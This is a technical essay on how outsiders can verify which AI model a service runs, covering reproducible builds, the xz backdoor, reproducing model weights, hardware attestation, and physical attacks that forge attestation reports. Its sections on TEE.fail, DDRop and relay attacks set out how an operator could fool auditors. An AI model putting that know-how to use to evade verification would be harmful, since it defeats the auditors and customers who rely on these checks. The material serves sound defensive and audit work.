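In *bits from the release team*, Gevers (2026) announced in May that Debian's software would keep a package out of the next release if it was new and did not reproduce, or if it had reproduced before and no longer did. Maintainers can ask for exceptions, as Gevers (2026) explained in a follow-up message. Existing packages that have never reproduced can stay for now.

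### Who actually rebuilds

A reproducible build protects users only if someone repeats it. Most Linux rebuilders use a program called rebuilderd, which monitors a distribution's archive and tries to rebuild whatever appears there. Levsen counted about five installations for Arch Linux, five or six for Debian and one for Fedora. Levsen, who helps run the main Debian service, urged the audience to set up more, asking "do you really want to put all your trust in me???"

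Five or six rebuilders are enough if they are independent, since it takes only one honest rebuilder to report a mismatch. But they all run rebuilderd, so a single bug in it could mislead all of them at once. Malicious code hidden in the prebuilt compilers they generally start from could do the same.

Few users' computers check rebuilders' results before installing software. Malka and colleagues listed what this would take: signed results from each rebuilder, a store of finished programs and a package manager that compares the two. They wrote in 2025 that, with few exceptions, none of this existed. In June 2026, Reproducible Builds described a demonstration for Debian that intercepts each download and asks two independent rebuilders for a signed confirmation before it allows the installation. Every other package the program needs must also pass. If each package had an independent 97.2% chance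 of passing, a program that needs 30 packages could be installed only 43% of the time. The core of the system does better, since every package in the basic container image of Debian's development version was reproducible by June 2026.

People who rebuild software also need a way to share their results. *Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) describes the monitoring of reproducibility as "largely unsolved" and presents a system in which many people who build Nix packages report the hashes of their builds to a common database.

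Releases become harder to check as they age. The July report of Reproducible Builds (2026) summarises a study by Nanni and colleagues of F-Droid, a store for open source Android apps. They tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had once confirmed as reproducible. Only 83% still built, and most of the failures happened because a component was no longer available. Of the versions that built, 94% were identical to the original, so a newcomer could still verify about 78% of the total. An auditor who wants to check a model service two years after an incident would need to have kept copies of every tool and library.

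### The xz backdoor

Like diverse double-compiling, a rebuild cannot reveal a backdoor in the source itself. The 2024 attack on xz shows that what a rebuild can reveal depends heavily on what counts as the source.

Xz is a compression tool that almost every Linux system includes. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the trust of its maintainer and became a maintainer too. Jia Tan then released two versions with a backdoor in February and March 2024. On some systems, the backdoor would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands through the remote-login service. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it in late March after noticing that logins took about half a second too long. By then it had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora.

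The backdoor had two parts. The malicious code sat in the project's public repository, disguised as damaged and compressed test files. An altered build script unpacked the code and inserted it into the program. Jia Tan put this script only in the release archive, the bundle that distributions download and build from, so anyone who read only the repository would not have seen the script.

Debian's rebuilders could not have caught this, because they also start from the release archive. They would have run the same script and produced the same backdoored file, so the hashes would have matched.

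Rebuilding from the repository would have produced a program without the backdoor, and comparing it with the distributed one would have revealed a mismatch. Comparing the archive with the repository would also have revealed the altered script. But release archives often contain generated files that are missing from the repository, so a reviewer might have dismissed the difference as routine. In 2026, Lucas Nussbaum announced debaudit, a Debian service for this earlier step. According to a notice by Giraud, it verifies the source packages themselves.

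No comparison would have flagged the disguised test files, because they were the same everywhere. If Jia Tan had risked putting the script in the repository too, every check of this kind would have passed. Only someone who studied the files, or noticed the program behaving oddly as Freund did, could have found the backdoor.

### Rebuilding an AI service

A model service consists of an operating system, the serving code that loads the model and answers requests, and the model's weights. Debian's figures show that outsiders can already rebuild most of a free operating system. Some of the code that runs on top of it is closed-source, including much of Nvidia's software for its AI chips. Outsiders can hash those files but can't rebuild them.

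Serving code is usually written in Python, and operators often package it in Docker containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs. Python packages and containers both often fail to rebuild identically. The July report of Reproducible Builds includes a study by Dietrich and colleagues of 12,180 popular releases on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. Two automatic rebuilding tools produced identical files in only 15.4% and 19.1% of their rebuilds. For containers, the February report of Reproducible Builds (2026) cites Solarin, who sampled 2,000 public code repositories with instructions for building a container. Only 56% built, and 2.7% of those gave identical results by default. Changing the build configuration raised that share to about 21%.

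These rates are for ordinary projects, most of which never tried to make their builds reproducible. A company that wanted outsiders to check its serving code could do much better, as Kettle did with its machine image. Cannon points out that Python packaging still has no defined way to do reproducible builds, and thinks such a method could work without any effort from package publishers.

Dietrich and colleagues suggest accepting files that differ only in harmless ways. Their tool, daleq4py, removes such differences before comparing files. Where the source was the same, it classified 60.2% and 78.9% of the two rebuilding tools' outputs as equivalent. This makes many more packages checkable, but it adds daleq4py's rules to the trusted computing base. If a rule wrongly treats a difference as harmless, an attacker can hide a change there.

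### Why nobody can yet rebuild the weights

Training resembles a software build in that code and data go in and a file comes out. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, lists what determines the result: the training code, the data, the settings, the random numbers in the order the machines drew them, the software tools and the hardware. Arithmetic on AI chips can vary slightly between runs, and each training step builds on the one before, so a tiny early difference can spread through billions of weights. The hash of the final file would then not match the original.

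The top class of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework requires developers to release the raw training data, intermediate versions and logs, but Hatta notes that even this does not guarantee that retraining will produce identical weights. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires only enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system, which would have a different hash.

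Exact repetition is possible on a smaller scale. Chen and colleagues, whom Hatta cites, exactly reproduced six open source deep learning models and one commercial model by recording the random choices and replacing the operations whose results varied. The developers of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, say that training can be repeatable on one platform and software version, but do not promise the same result on others.

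Showing that the evaluated model is the one now being served does not require rebuilding the weights, because identical weights have identical hashes however the company trained them. Rebuilding would instead support the claim that the model came from the stated data and code, with no poisoned data or undisclosed extra training. Hatta argues that nobody can check this by reading a trillion weights, so the only available audit is to repeat the training procedure.

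### A proposal for reproducible AI

Hatta's paper compares reproducibility to copyleft, the licensing rule that anyone who passes on a program must pass on its source too. It sets out seven requirements, aimed mainly at future systems that can improve themselves:

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| R1: complete inputs | A machine-readable list of everything that determines the model, including the exact training data |
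| R2: deterministic training | The same inputs give the same weights or, where that is infeasible, weights within a stated tolerance |
| R3: tools and hardware | The developer names the exact hardware, or supplies software that removes the differences between machines |
| R4: outside checkers | Independent organisations retrain models, or at least rerun them, and publish hashes of the results |
| R5: a log of self-improvement | A signed record, open only to additions, of every change that a system makes to its own code, data or weights |
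| R6: recursive verifiability | Any change that a system makes to itself keeps it reproducible |
| R7: affordable checking | Demands that match the size of the model and the cost of computing |

This position paper reports no trial of the scheme. Hatta concedes that R6 is a research target that no existing design demonstrably meets, and that requiring full reproduction of a trillion-parameter model is not meaningful at 2026 prices. Many developers also cannot legally share their training data because it contains personal information or other people's copyrighted work, and R1 rules out substituting a similar dataset.

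Some of the compromises weaken the check. Once R2 allows a tolerance, rebuilders can't just compare hashes, and someone could try to hide a small change within that tolerance. If R3 ties a model to one type of chip, every rebuilder needs that chip, and its faults can affect all their results. Rerunning a model under R4 confirms that the published weights give the published answers, but doesn't show how the developer produced those weights.

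Hatta would make checking much cheaper by letting outsiders rebuild only parts of the training. A developer could publish the weights at regular intervals, and a checker could repeat the training from one saved version to the next and see whether the result matches. This can easily miss a single act of tampering. If a developer secretly altered one of 100 stretches between saved versions and a checker repeated five at random, the chance of catching it would be 5%. For a 95% chance, the checker would have to repeat 95 of them.

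Hatta also considers the objection that such rules would favour large companies, which can afford to comply. In response, he proposes scaling the duties to the size of the model, starting with small specialised models and leaving the checking to neutral consortia. He also wants advanced systems in government procurement, defence and safety-critical medicine to meet at least R1 to R4. Buyers in those fields may well want the largest models, but Hatta says outsiders could afford to repeat at most a sample of those models' training.

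## How a chip vouches for the software it runs

A customer who has rebuilt a company's serving code knows which hash to expect, but cannot see what the company's server runs. The server's own report is not enough, because a dishonest operator can program it to return the expected hash whatever else is running. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, writes of such self-reports that "the witness is also the suspect". In remote attestation, the hardware measures the software and signs the result with a key that the operator cannot read.

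### From a factory secret to a checked report

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the steps for one widely used system. SEV-SNP turns a virtual machine, a complete simulated computer, into an enclave. Normally the hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines, can read and change everything inside them. SEV-SNP encrypts the enclave's memory with a key the hypervisor never has. A small secure processor on the same chip launches the enclave, measures it and signs reports about it.

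At the factory, AMD fuses a secret into each chip that no software is supposed to be able to read. If the secret were in an ordinary file, the operator could copy it and sign reports about software that no secure chip had measured.

The chip derives a signing key from this secret and the version numbers of its firmware (the built-in software that runs the secure processor). The calculation works in only one direction, so someone who steals the key for an old, flawed version can't work out the key for the repaired one. If the key never changed, the thief could keep forging reports even after AMD had fixed the flaw. Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), an industry standard, applies the same idea to the first code a device runs. Electronic Design's *Establishing Unique Identity and Security for Cost-Sensitive Embedded Products*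 explains that in devices built this way, each layer of software creates a secret for the next layer and erases its own before handing over control.

The verifier also needs evidence that the key belongs to a real AMD chip. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key, which signs a certificate for the chip's own key. Without the certificate, anyone could generate a key on a laptop and sign a fake report that looks valid. The verifier should keep its own copy of AMD's root key, because an attacker on the network could substitute a fake one. It should also check AMD's list of revoked certificates.

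Next comes the measuring. The secure processor loads the enclave's first software in small blocks of memory called pages, and updates a running hash after each one:

new hash = SHA-384(old hash, hash of the page, its address, its type, its permissions)

Each value depends on the one before it, so changing one byte or loading the same pages in a different order changes the final measurement. Without the measurement, the report would show only that some program is running on a genuine chip.

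The first software then has to check the next layer before starting it. Commonly, the enclave's firmware contains a table of hashes for the operating system's kernel and start-up files, and compares each file with the table as it loads. Since the secure processor has already measured the table, the final measurement covers those files too. If one layer starts the next without checking it, the verifier learns nothing about that next layer or any software loaded after it.

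When the enclave requests a report, the secure processor signs about one kilobyte of data. The report contains the measurement, the firmware versions, settings such as whether debugging is on, and 64 bytes that the enclave can set to any value. Without the signature, the operator could edit the report on its way to the customer.

Those 64 bytes have two uses. One is to carry the verifier's nonce, which prevents the operator from changing the software and continuing to send an old report. Sokolov tested this on an emulated security chip. A fresh report passed, and the same report failed when the verifier sent a new nonce. When Sokolov substituted a different hash for the model's, the signature was still valid but the measurement no longer matched. The test shows that the protocol works, but it used neither a real model nor secure hardware, so it doesn't show that any particular chip is safe.

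The other use is to tie the report to the customer's connection. Without that tie, an operator could run a modified server alongside an unmodified enclave. The server would forward the customer's nonce to the enclave, pass the enclave's genuine report back, and read everything the customer then types. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes this gap, in which the server's identity and the attestation can both be valid but belong to different machines.

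The enclave creates a new key pair for the encrypted connection and puts a hash of the public key in the report, along with the nonce. A doctored server can still forward the report, but it cannot decrypt what the customer sends to that key. *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls designs weak if their reports include only a nonce. If the report also covers the connection's own data, the attacker has to obtain a private key from inside the enclave.

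Finally, the verifier compares the measurement with the reference value and checks the firmware version and settings. If it skips this step, a genuine enclave running a program that copies every prompt to the operator will pass. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) points out that attestation does not improve security if the verifier only logs results that nobody reads. A customer's software should therefore send nothing until the check succeeds.

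### What each kind measures

Four kinds of hardware matter most for AI services. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip that records the hashes of software as a computer starts. Software can change the chip's registers only by extending them, which replaces the old value with a hash of the old value and the new entry. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect virtual machines, and Nvidia's confidential mode extends the protection to GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in AI.

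| Kind | What it protects | Measured at launch | Measured while running |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM | Its own keys and registers, but not the computer's memory | Firmware, boot loader and kernel, in order | Files as Linux opens them, if the operator turns this on |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | Its firmware and, in some set-ups, its kernel and start-up files | Nothing in the chip's own report, though a simulated TPM inside the enclave can add records |
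| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | Its firmware and initial configuration | Kernel, boot settings and later events, in four registers that software in the enclave extends |
| Nvidia confidential mode | GPU memory and the data going in and out | GPU firmware and settings, in 64 records | No measurement of the model |

Intel also has an older system, SGX, which protects a single program. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) points out that TDX is easier to use, but the customer has to trust the virtual machine's whole operating system.

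A GPU needs its own attestation, which the enclave on the main processor normally checks before sending the GPU any data. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) traces this process for Nvidia's chips. Each GPU has a fused identity key and derives a second key from its secret and its firmware. Five certificates link the second key to Nvidia's root. The driver supplies the root certificate, but the enclave replaces it with its own copy in case someone has tampered with the driver. The enclave then asks Nvidia whether any certificates have been revoked and downloads the reference values from Nvidia.

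Large models run on several GPUs at once, so the network between them matters too. On Nvidia's B300, the evidence available to the customer does not cover the software that controls this network, according to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026).

None of the four automatically measures the model. The launch measurement leaves out whatever the enclave later loads from disk, which usually includes the weights. A server could therefore pass every check above and still run a different model from the one the evaluators tested. To prevent this, developers can have the enclave record the weights' hash in a running register, or they can write the expected hash into the measured software and make it reject any file that doesn't match. Sokolov notes that not all operators do this today.

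Even an enclave that hashes every file it opens can miss an attack. An intruder who exploits a bug can change a program in memory without changing the files, and the measurements will stay the same.

### What it costs to run AI this way

Published figures for the slowdown range from about 1% to 40%. Chrapek and colleagues ran Meta's Llama 2 models in Intel enclaves without GPUs and lost less than 10% of throughput, the amount of text produced per second. The loss under TDX rose to 12–24% when a model ran across two processors, partly because the hardware encrypts the data passing between them. On Nvidia's H100 GPU they lost 4–8%, and less with larger workloads. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the newer H200.

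*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) measured a larger penalty. Throughput on a single H100 fell 15% for a small model, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens (word fragments) per second, and 17% for a larger one, from 994 to 820. The paper gives these drops as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the lower throughput. Wang and colleagues advise operators to reserve 15–25% more capacity.

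Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain much of this variation in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran the same workloads on Nvidia's B200 with protection on and off. The GPU calculated just as fast either way, but encryption delayed each instruction sent to it by about 12 microseconds. A simulated step of text generation, with about 181 separate instructions, took 2.4 times as long with protection on. When the software bundled all the instructions into one package, the step took only 4% longer.

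| Study | Hardware and task | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Intel processors, answering prompts | Under 10% on one processor |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, answering prompts | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100, answering prompts | 15–17% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, answering prompts, tuned software | 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, answering prompts, standard software | 30–40% |
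| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10–13% |

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which makes Kettle and has an interest in a low figure. But *The Serialized Bridge* also found that most of the loss on this generation of GPUs comes from software written for unprotected machines. Before its fixes, protection reduced throughput by 26% on one workload and made models take 34 times as long to load. An AI company willing to tune its software can no longer plausibly say that enclaves are too slow for answering customers.

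### Where the reference value comes from

The earlier steps give the verifier a number it can rely on, but the meaning of that number depends on where the reference value comes from.

If the software is open source and its build is reproducible, the verifier can compute the value, as with Kettle's machine image. For SEV-SNP, the verifier builds the firmware, kernel and start-up files, then gives them, the kernel's settings and the number of virtual processors to a free tool called sev-snp-measure. If the company publishes the finished program but not its source, the verifier can still compute the hash and examine the program.

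If the company publishes neither, it has to supply the value itself, and a match shows only that, in Imamura's words, "something with this digest" is running. If the company wrote a program that leaks every conversation and published its hash, the check would still pass. The Trusted Computing Group likewise says that a hash is meaningful only when tied to something like an audit. It adds that an unexplained hash offers no protection if a government forces a cloud provider to install a doctored program.

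Verifiers can also accept any software that carries an approved signature. This saves them from updating their reference values with every release, but it lets whoever holds the signing key approve anything.

Commercial services have often fallen short even where the chips work as intended. Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, examined five services from Microsoft, Amazon and Google that run customers' software in enclaves. In all five, the customer still had to trust the cloud company:

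- Microsoft's firmware was closed, so customers could not reproduce its measurement.
- Google's firmware was closed too, and customers could only compare its measurement with values from Google.
- Amazon's firmware was open and anyone could rebuild it, but the measurement covered nothing else. Amazon's own closed tools modified the operating system before launch, and customers had no way to check the result.

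These findings date from March 2025, but *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) reports that customers still often get little or no view of the code running inside their virtual machines.

Secret weights are less of an obstacle than secret code to verifying that the model now being served is the one that was evaluated. An independent evaluator can hash the weights during the tests and publish the hash as the reference value. Customers can then check that the server's weights have the same hash without seeing the weights. But secret serving code could load the right weights, report their hash and answer from another model, so outsiders need to inspect that code or have other evidence of what it does.

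### Who runs the check

Birkholz and colleagues describe two common arrangements. In the "passport" model, the server obtains a signed verdict from a verifier and shows it to each customer. In the "background check" model, the customer receives the evidence and passes it to a verifier. Either way, a customer who does not run the verifier depends on whoever does.

Intel originally checked SGX reports through its own online service. It later introduced a system that lets other organisations run the check themselves (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022, *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified*). When the chip maker runs the service, customers have to trust it only slightly more than they already do, since a dishonest maker could issue false certificates anyway. But an attacker who broke into the service could also make it return false results.

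A service run by the cloud operator is worse, because customers must again trust the party that attestation was meant to exclude. Microsoft's verification service runs in its own enclave, but its code is closed. According to Eisoldt and colleagues, customers can compare its measurement only with a value from Microsoft. They also found that Microsoft's virtual machines obtained one hardware report at start-up and reused it. A customer's nonce therefore showed only that the service's verdict was new, even if the hardware report behind it was old.

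The chip maker and the cloud operator can also be the same company. Amazon, for example, runs its own cloud and designs the Nitro system that isolates some of its customers' enclaves. Eisoldt and colleagues left Nitro out of their comparison for this reason.

Customers of Amazon's and Google's SEV-SNP services could fetch the reports directly and check them with open source tools. An ordinary laptop can do this, since the check only involves verifying a few signatures and comparing some values. The customer still needs certificates and revocation lists from the chip maker, but no longer has to accept anyone's verdict. Doing every check is harder. Asad and colleagues warn that a verifier who accepts a valid signature without looking at the 64 bytes may be accepting a replay or a report about another machine.

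Few people will run such a tool by hand, so an app or a web page usually has to run it for them. If the AI company supplies the app, the company controls the check again, even though the check runs on the customer's device. An app from someone else, or one that outsiders can rebuild, avoids this problem.

### When two enclaves must check each other

Sometimes both sides have secrets. An evaluator might keep test questions in one enclave, and an AI company might keep its model in another. Before the enclaves exchange anything, each has to verify the other's attestation, so each needs the other's reference value.

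The obvious approach is to write each measurement into the other program, but this never ends. Adding B's measurement to A changes A's code and therefore A's measurement. B then needs the new value for A, which changes B, and so on. Engineers have several ways around this:

- An outside authority approves the measurements, and the enclaves look them up. Both sides then have to trust the authority.
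- The host supplies the other enclave's measurement at launch, in a field that the report includes but the measurement does not. The enclave cannot tell what code that value stands for.
- Both enclaves run one large program that can play either role. Each then expects the other to have its own measurement, but must contain code that it never uses.
- In a system called MAGE, both enclaves carry an identical list of half-finished hashes and load it last. Each can then complete the other's measurement, but this depends on how the particular hardware computes its hashes.

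Imamura (2026), in *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem*, offers a more general solution, based on a result that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. Write run(e, x) for the output of the program with source code e on input x. Kleene proved that for every computable function f there is a program e such that

run(e, x) = f(e, x) for every x.

In other words, a program can use its own complete source code without receiving it from outside. Thompson's self-printing program is a simple example. A later version of the theorem covers several programs at once. For two, it guarantees source codes A and B such that

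run(A, x) = f(A, B, x) and run(B, x) = g(A, B, x).

Here f and g describe what each program should do, including how it checks the other.

Imamura gives both programs the same block of data, which contains a template for each of them. A uses the block to reconstruct B's exact source, builds it and computes the measurement. It then compares this value with the one in B's signed report, and B does the same for A. Neither program contains a measurement, so there is nothing to update and no circular dependency. The builds have to be reproducible, or the computed values will not match the real ones.

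In one of Imamura's two tests of the method, two Python programs attested each other using emulated TPMs rather than secure hardware. In the other, two enclaves on Amazon's Nitro system each rebuilt the other and computed its reference value in just under seven seconds, but they did not exchange reports. The programs were tiny, and Imamura expects larger ones to take longer and need more memory. Building the programs beforehand in a separate enclave could avoid the delay, if both sides trust that enclave's hardware.

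The method needs no outside authority, and an auditor who has the source of one program can reconstruct the other and see exactly what each will accept. In the current version, changing either program changes both measurements, so the operators have to redeploy both. A bigger limitation for AI companies is that each enclave contains the other's full source code. MAGE can handle secret code because it shares only hashes, but each side then knows only that something with the right hash is running.

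## What hardware cannot prove when the audited party owns the machine

Cloud companies adopted enclaves to reassure their customers. A hospital, for example, could rent a server without letting the cloud company's software read its patient records. In a security review, Google (2023) described Intel TDX as assuring customers that Google could not read their data, even with full control of the software on the host machine.

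Enclaves are designed to protect secrets from whoever controls the machine. In an audit, the company being audited may own the server and the building, and it usually writes the software inside the enclave too. It has no reason to steal secrets from the enclave, because the model is its own, but it would gain from a false report with a genuine signature.

AMD's SEV-SNP design assumes that a cloud company may attack through the hypervisor but will not tamper with the running hardware. Asad and colleagues point out that this is odd, because in most clouds the same company runs the hypervisor and houses the machines. A hospital may be able to accept this assumption, since the cloud company has little to gain from the hospital's records and a lot to lose. An auditor can't assume the same of a company whose own claim is in question.

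Sokolov compares attestation to an aircraft's flight recorder, which investigators trust because the manufacturer seals it and the crew has no control over how it is opened and read. But an AI company that runs its own data centre has physical possession of the hardware that produces the attestation.

### What the makers exclude

The chip makers' own documents set out these limits. Singh's slides for AMD say SEV-SNP does not protect against attacks on the voltage or data connections of a running machine. Intel (2025) says the memory encryption in its server chips gives limited secrecy against someone with physical access and no protection against that person altering the data.

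Nvidia promises more physical protection than Intel or AMD. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, list as a goal protection against "basic physical attacks", including devices that tap the connections to memory, and exclude only "sophisticated" attacks. But Nvidia's GPUs work alongside a main processor from Intel or AMD, and the white paper leaves the protection of that processor's memory to its maker. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection "regardless of where the platform or workload is running", but this depends on processors whose makers say others are responsible for physical security.

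Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model" enclaves are supposed to cover. The makers can answer that they published their exclusion of physical attacks years ago. This dispute hardly matters to an auditor, because nobody promises the protection an audit needs.

### Physical attacks since 2025

Four attacks have shown how little the excluded kind of tampering costs. KU Leuven researchers published Battering RAM in 2025, and the university put the cost of its hardware at under 50 euros. WireTap, from the same autumn, needed about $1,000 of equipment, according to The Hacker News (2025). Both worked only on servers with an older type of memory, but TEE.fail, made public that October, worked on current servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) put the attack's cost at under $1,000, where earlier work had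 estimated about $170,000 for this kind of equipment. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented a device that costs $159 in parts and that an attacker can install in one brief visit.

| Attack | Products affected | Cost of equipment | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Secrets, including Intel attestation keys |
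| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX | About $1,000 | Secrets, including attestation keys |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Forged reports on Intel, secrets on AMD |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | $159 in parts | Secrets and forged reports on Intel TDX, interference with enclaves on AMD |

An AI company could easily have afforded even the $170,000, so for an audit the price matters less than the last column. An auditor has more to fear from forged reports than from the loss of secrecy, which is what a customer with private data fears most.

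In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from Intel machines that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. With that key they could sign a report about any software running on any processor, even without an enclave. They also passed Nvidia's check with a report from a different computer while their own GPU jobs ran unprotected. One application they defeated this way was a front end for a language model.

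A company that wanted to pass off one model as another could therefore attack a single machine, once and in private, and steal its signing key. It could then use that key to sign reports for all its servers, unless the verifier checks which chip each report came from.

With DDRop, a virtual machine with a back door on Intel TDX obtained a valid report containing the measurement of a legitimate one. TDX has an optional, stronger mode, and Intel recommends that kind of protection against attacks like Battering RAM. According to De Meulemeester and colleagues, the stronger mode would stop an operator from tampering with other people's enclaves, but the operator could still forge the measurement of its own. The mode would therefore protect the hospital, but the operator could still give the auditor a forged measurement.

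Neither AMD nor Intel treated the 2025 attacks as flaws in its products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope, and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to a separate report. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves Intel's position unchanged. The company had already decided not to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and it advised relying parties to check how well a platform is physically protected.

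Chip makers have closed some gaps. Asad and colleagues describe how AMD responded to BadRAM, an earlier memory attack, by adding a start-up check whose result appears in the attestation report. But Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update can change the memory encryption in existing processors. Older SGX chips for personal computers had stronger encryption, but it covered only 512 megabytes, while the server versions cover up to a terabyte. *TEE Anchor* notes that Intel has discontinued the older design, partly because of its performance, and that a hardware fix is not expected soon.

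### What stays trusted without any attack

Even if nobody could touch the machine, the verifier would still have to trust the chip's maker. For SEV-SNP, Asad and colleagues list what a verifier must assume about AMD: it put no back door in the chip during manufacturing, it keeps its root keys safe, its secure processor's firmware has no exploitable flaws, and its key service issues authentic certificates. They describe the result as trading trust in many parties "for concentrated trust in one".

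Outsiders can check little of this because much of the low-level code is closed. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) found that only one component of Nvidia's system, a driver module, was open source, and the researchers had to guess how parts of the rest worked.

Attacks that need no physical access have already broken the assumption about firmware more than once. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software attack that lets a malicious operator forge valid SEV-SNP reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another that extracts the root attestation secret from an earlier generation of AMD server chips. Anyone with that secret can also derive the signing keys for later firmware versions, so updating the firmware does not help.

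The maker's government is also part of the trust root. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies, and the US government could secretly order any of them to issue a false certificate or hand over a key. This may not worry an American customer, but it would worry a foreign government that relies on attestation to check an American AI company.

### Is that tolerable?

There is a good argument for trusting a hardware report even when the audited party owns the machine. To fake a report without breaking the hardware, the operator needs help from the chip maker, which would be risking its whole business to help one customer lie. If the operator is dishonest with probability 0.1, the maker would collude with probability 0.01, and the two are independent, the chance of such a forgery is 0.001. A back door in a mass-produced processor would also be present in the machines of banks, armies and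 rival AI companies, many of which have the skill and the motive to look for it.

Sokolov favours hardware attestation but concedes that it "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it", because people must still trust the maker's endorsements, the verifier's independence and the supply chain. Both parts of the argument also have gaps. The maker could certify a key that belongs to no chip and give it to one operator, instead of putting a back door in every chip, and other customers would see no difference in their hardware. If the operator can attack its own machine, it doesn't need to collude with anyone, and the risk in the example goes back up from 0.001 to 0.1.

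The strength of attestation as evidence depends on who holds the server. It is strong evidence when an AI company rents machines in someone else's guarded data centre, because the company would need an accomplice there to tamper with them. A company that owns the building can alter what the hardware reports without anyone noticing, so it controls the trust root.

### Why nobody can just look inside the chip

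An inspector who suspects the chip itself will find it hard to examine. A modern server processor has tens of billions of transistors beneath more than a dozen layers of wiring, with details much smaller than the wavelength of visible light. To see the lower layers, a laboratory has to open the package, strip the layers off one at a time and photograph each with an electron microscope, which destroys the chip. X-ray methods can see through the layers, but so far only over small areas.

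Pictures of a chip have to be compared with a reference, but chipmakers keep their designs secret. The pictures can also miss sabotage, because changing the impurities in a patch of silicon alters how a transistor behaves without changing how the wiring looks.

Testing the chip from outside leaves it intact but can't rule out hidden behavior that only a particular input triggers. If the trigger is a single 128-bit number, a tester who tries a billion numbers a second would need about 10²² years to try every possible value.

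An inspector who destroys a few chips can find a trap in the templates, because all chips from one production run share them. A chip that somebody altered or swapped individually is much harder to find. One doctored processor may be all the company needs, and if there is one among 10,000, destroying 100 at random gives the inspector a 1% chance of picking it.

### Open designs

One remedy is to publish the design of the part that holds the keys. The non-profit lowRISC coordinates OpenTitan, an open source design for a security chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra, an open source block that chipmakers build into a larger processor to hold its identity key and measure its firmware. Anyone can read these designs, attack them and report faults, as outsiders did with the Lean kernel.

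But a customer can't compare a finished chip with its published design the way a rebuilder compares two files. The factory still installs secrets, and everything around the open block may stay closed. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, Ruiloba Portilla (2025) writes that a root of trust in hardware is harder to compromise than one in firmware, but also harder to repair. He recommends keeping the root as small and simple as possible.

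Open roots would help against some of the physical attacks. A root that never lets its signing key leave the chip makes that key harder to steal, and key theft was the main damage TEE.fail did on Intel's platforms. Such a root would not have stopped DDRop, where the genuine key signed a false measurement.

### Several makers at once

A verifier could also demand reports from more than one maker, but if one report depends on the other, this adds a party to trust. Servers with an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU already produce two reports. These do different jobs, and the verifier relies on the Intel side to show that both come from the same machine. Chuang and colleagues could therefore use a GPU report from another computer once they had broken Intel's part.

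Real redundancy would mean running the model on machines from different makers, such as Intel and AMD, and comparing the answers. This protects against one dishonest maker or one leaked root key. It does much less against an owner who can open both servers. TEE.fail and DDRop affected both makers' products because both makers had given up some protection in order to encrypt large memories. There are also few makers to choose from. Arm has a competing design called CCA, but *TEE Anchor* had to test it on an emulator in 2026 after finding no production hardware. Rivals who trust none of these makers need designs that avoid shared chips.

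### Guarded premises

Since the makers leave physical security to whoever hosts the machine, several schemes now let a verifier find out who that is. Most rely on the fact that each processor has a unique identifier, which someone can vouch for with a signature. *TEE Anchor* compares them:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for cloud companies registered with it | Covers only SEV-SNP, and seemingly only cloud companies |
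| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Covers only SGX and TDX |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that manages machines | Depends on that organisation's physical security |
| Proof of Cloud | Several organisations, by majority vote | Registration is costly, and verifiers need a shared database |

These checks take the verifier little time, with TEE Anchor's adding about five milliseconds. They also block the simplest fraud, in which a company steals a key from a chip on a workbench and uses it to sign for a data centre, because the maker's certificate ties the stolen key to a chip that isn't on the list.

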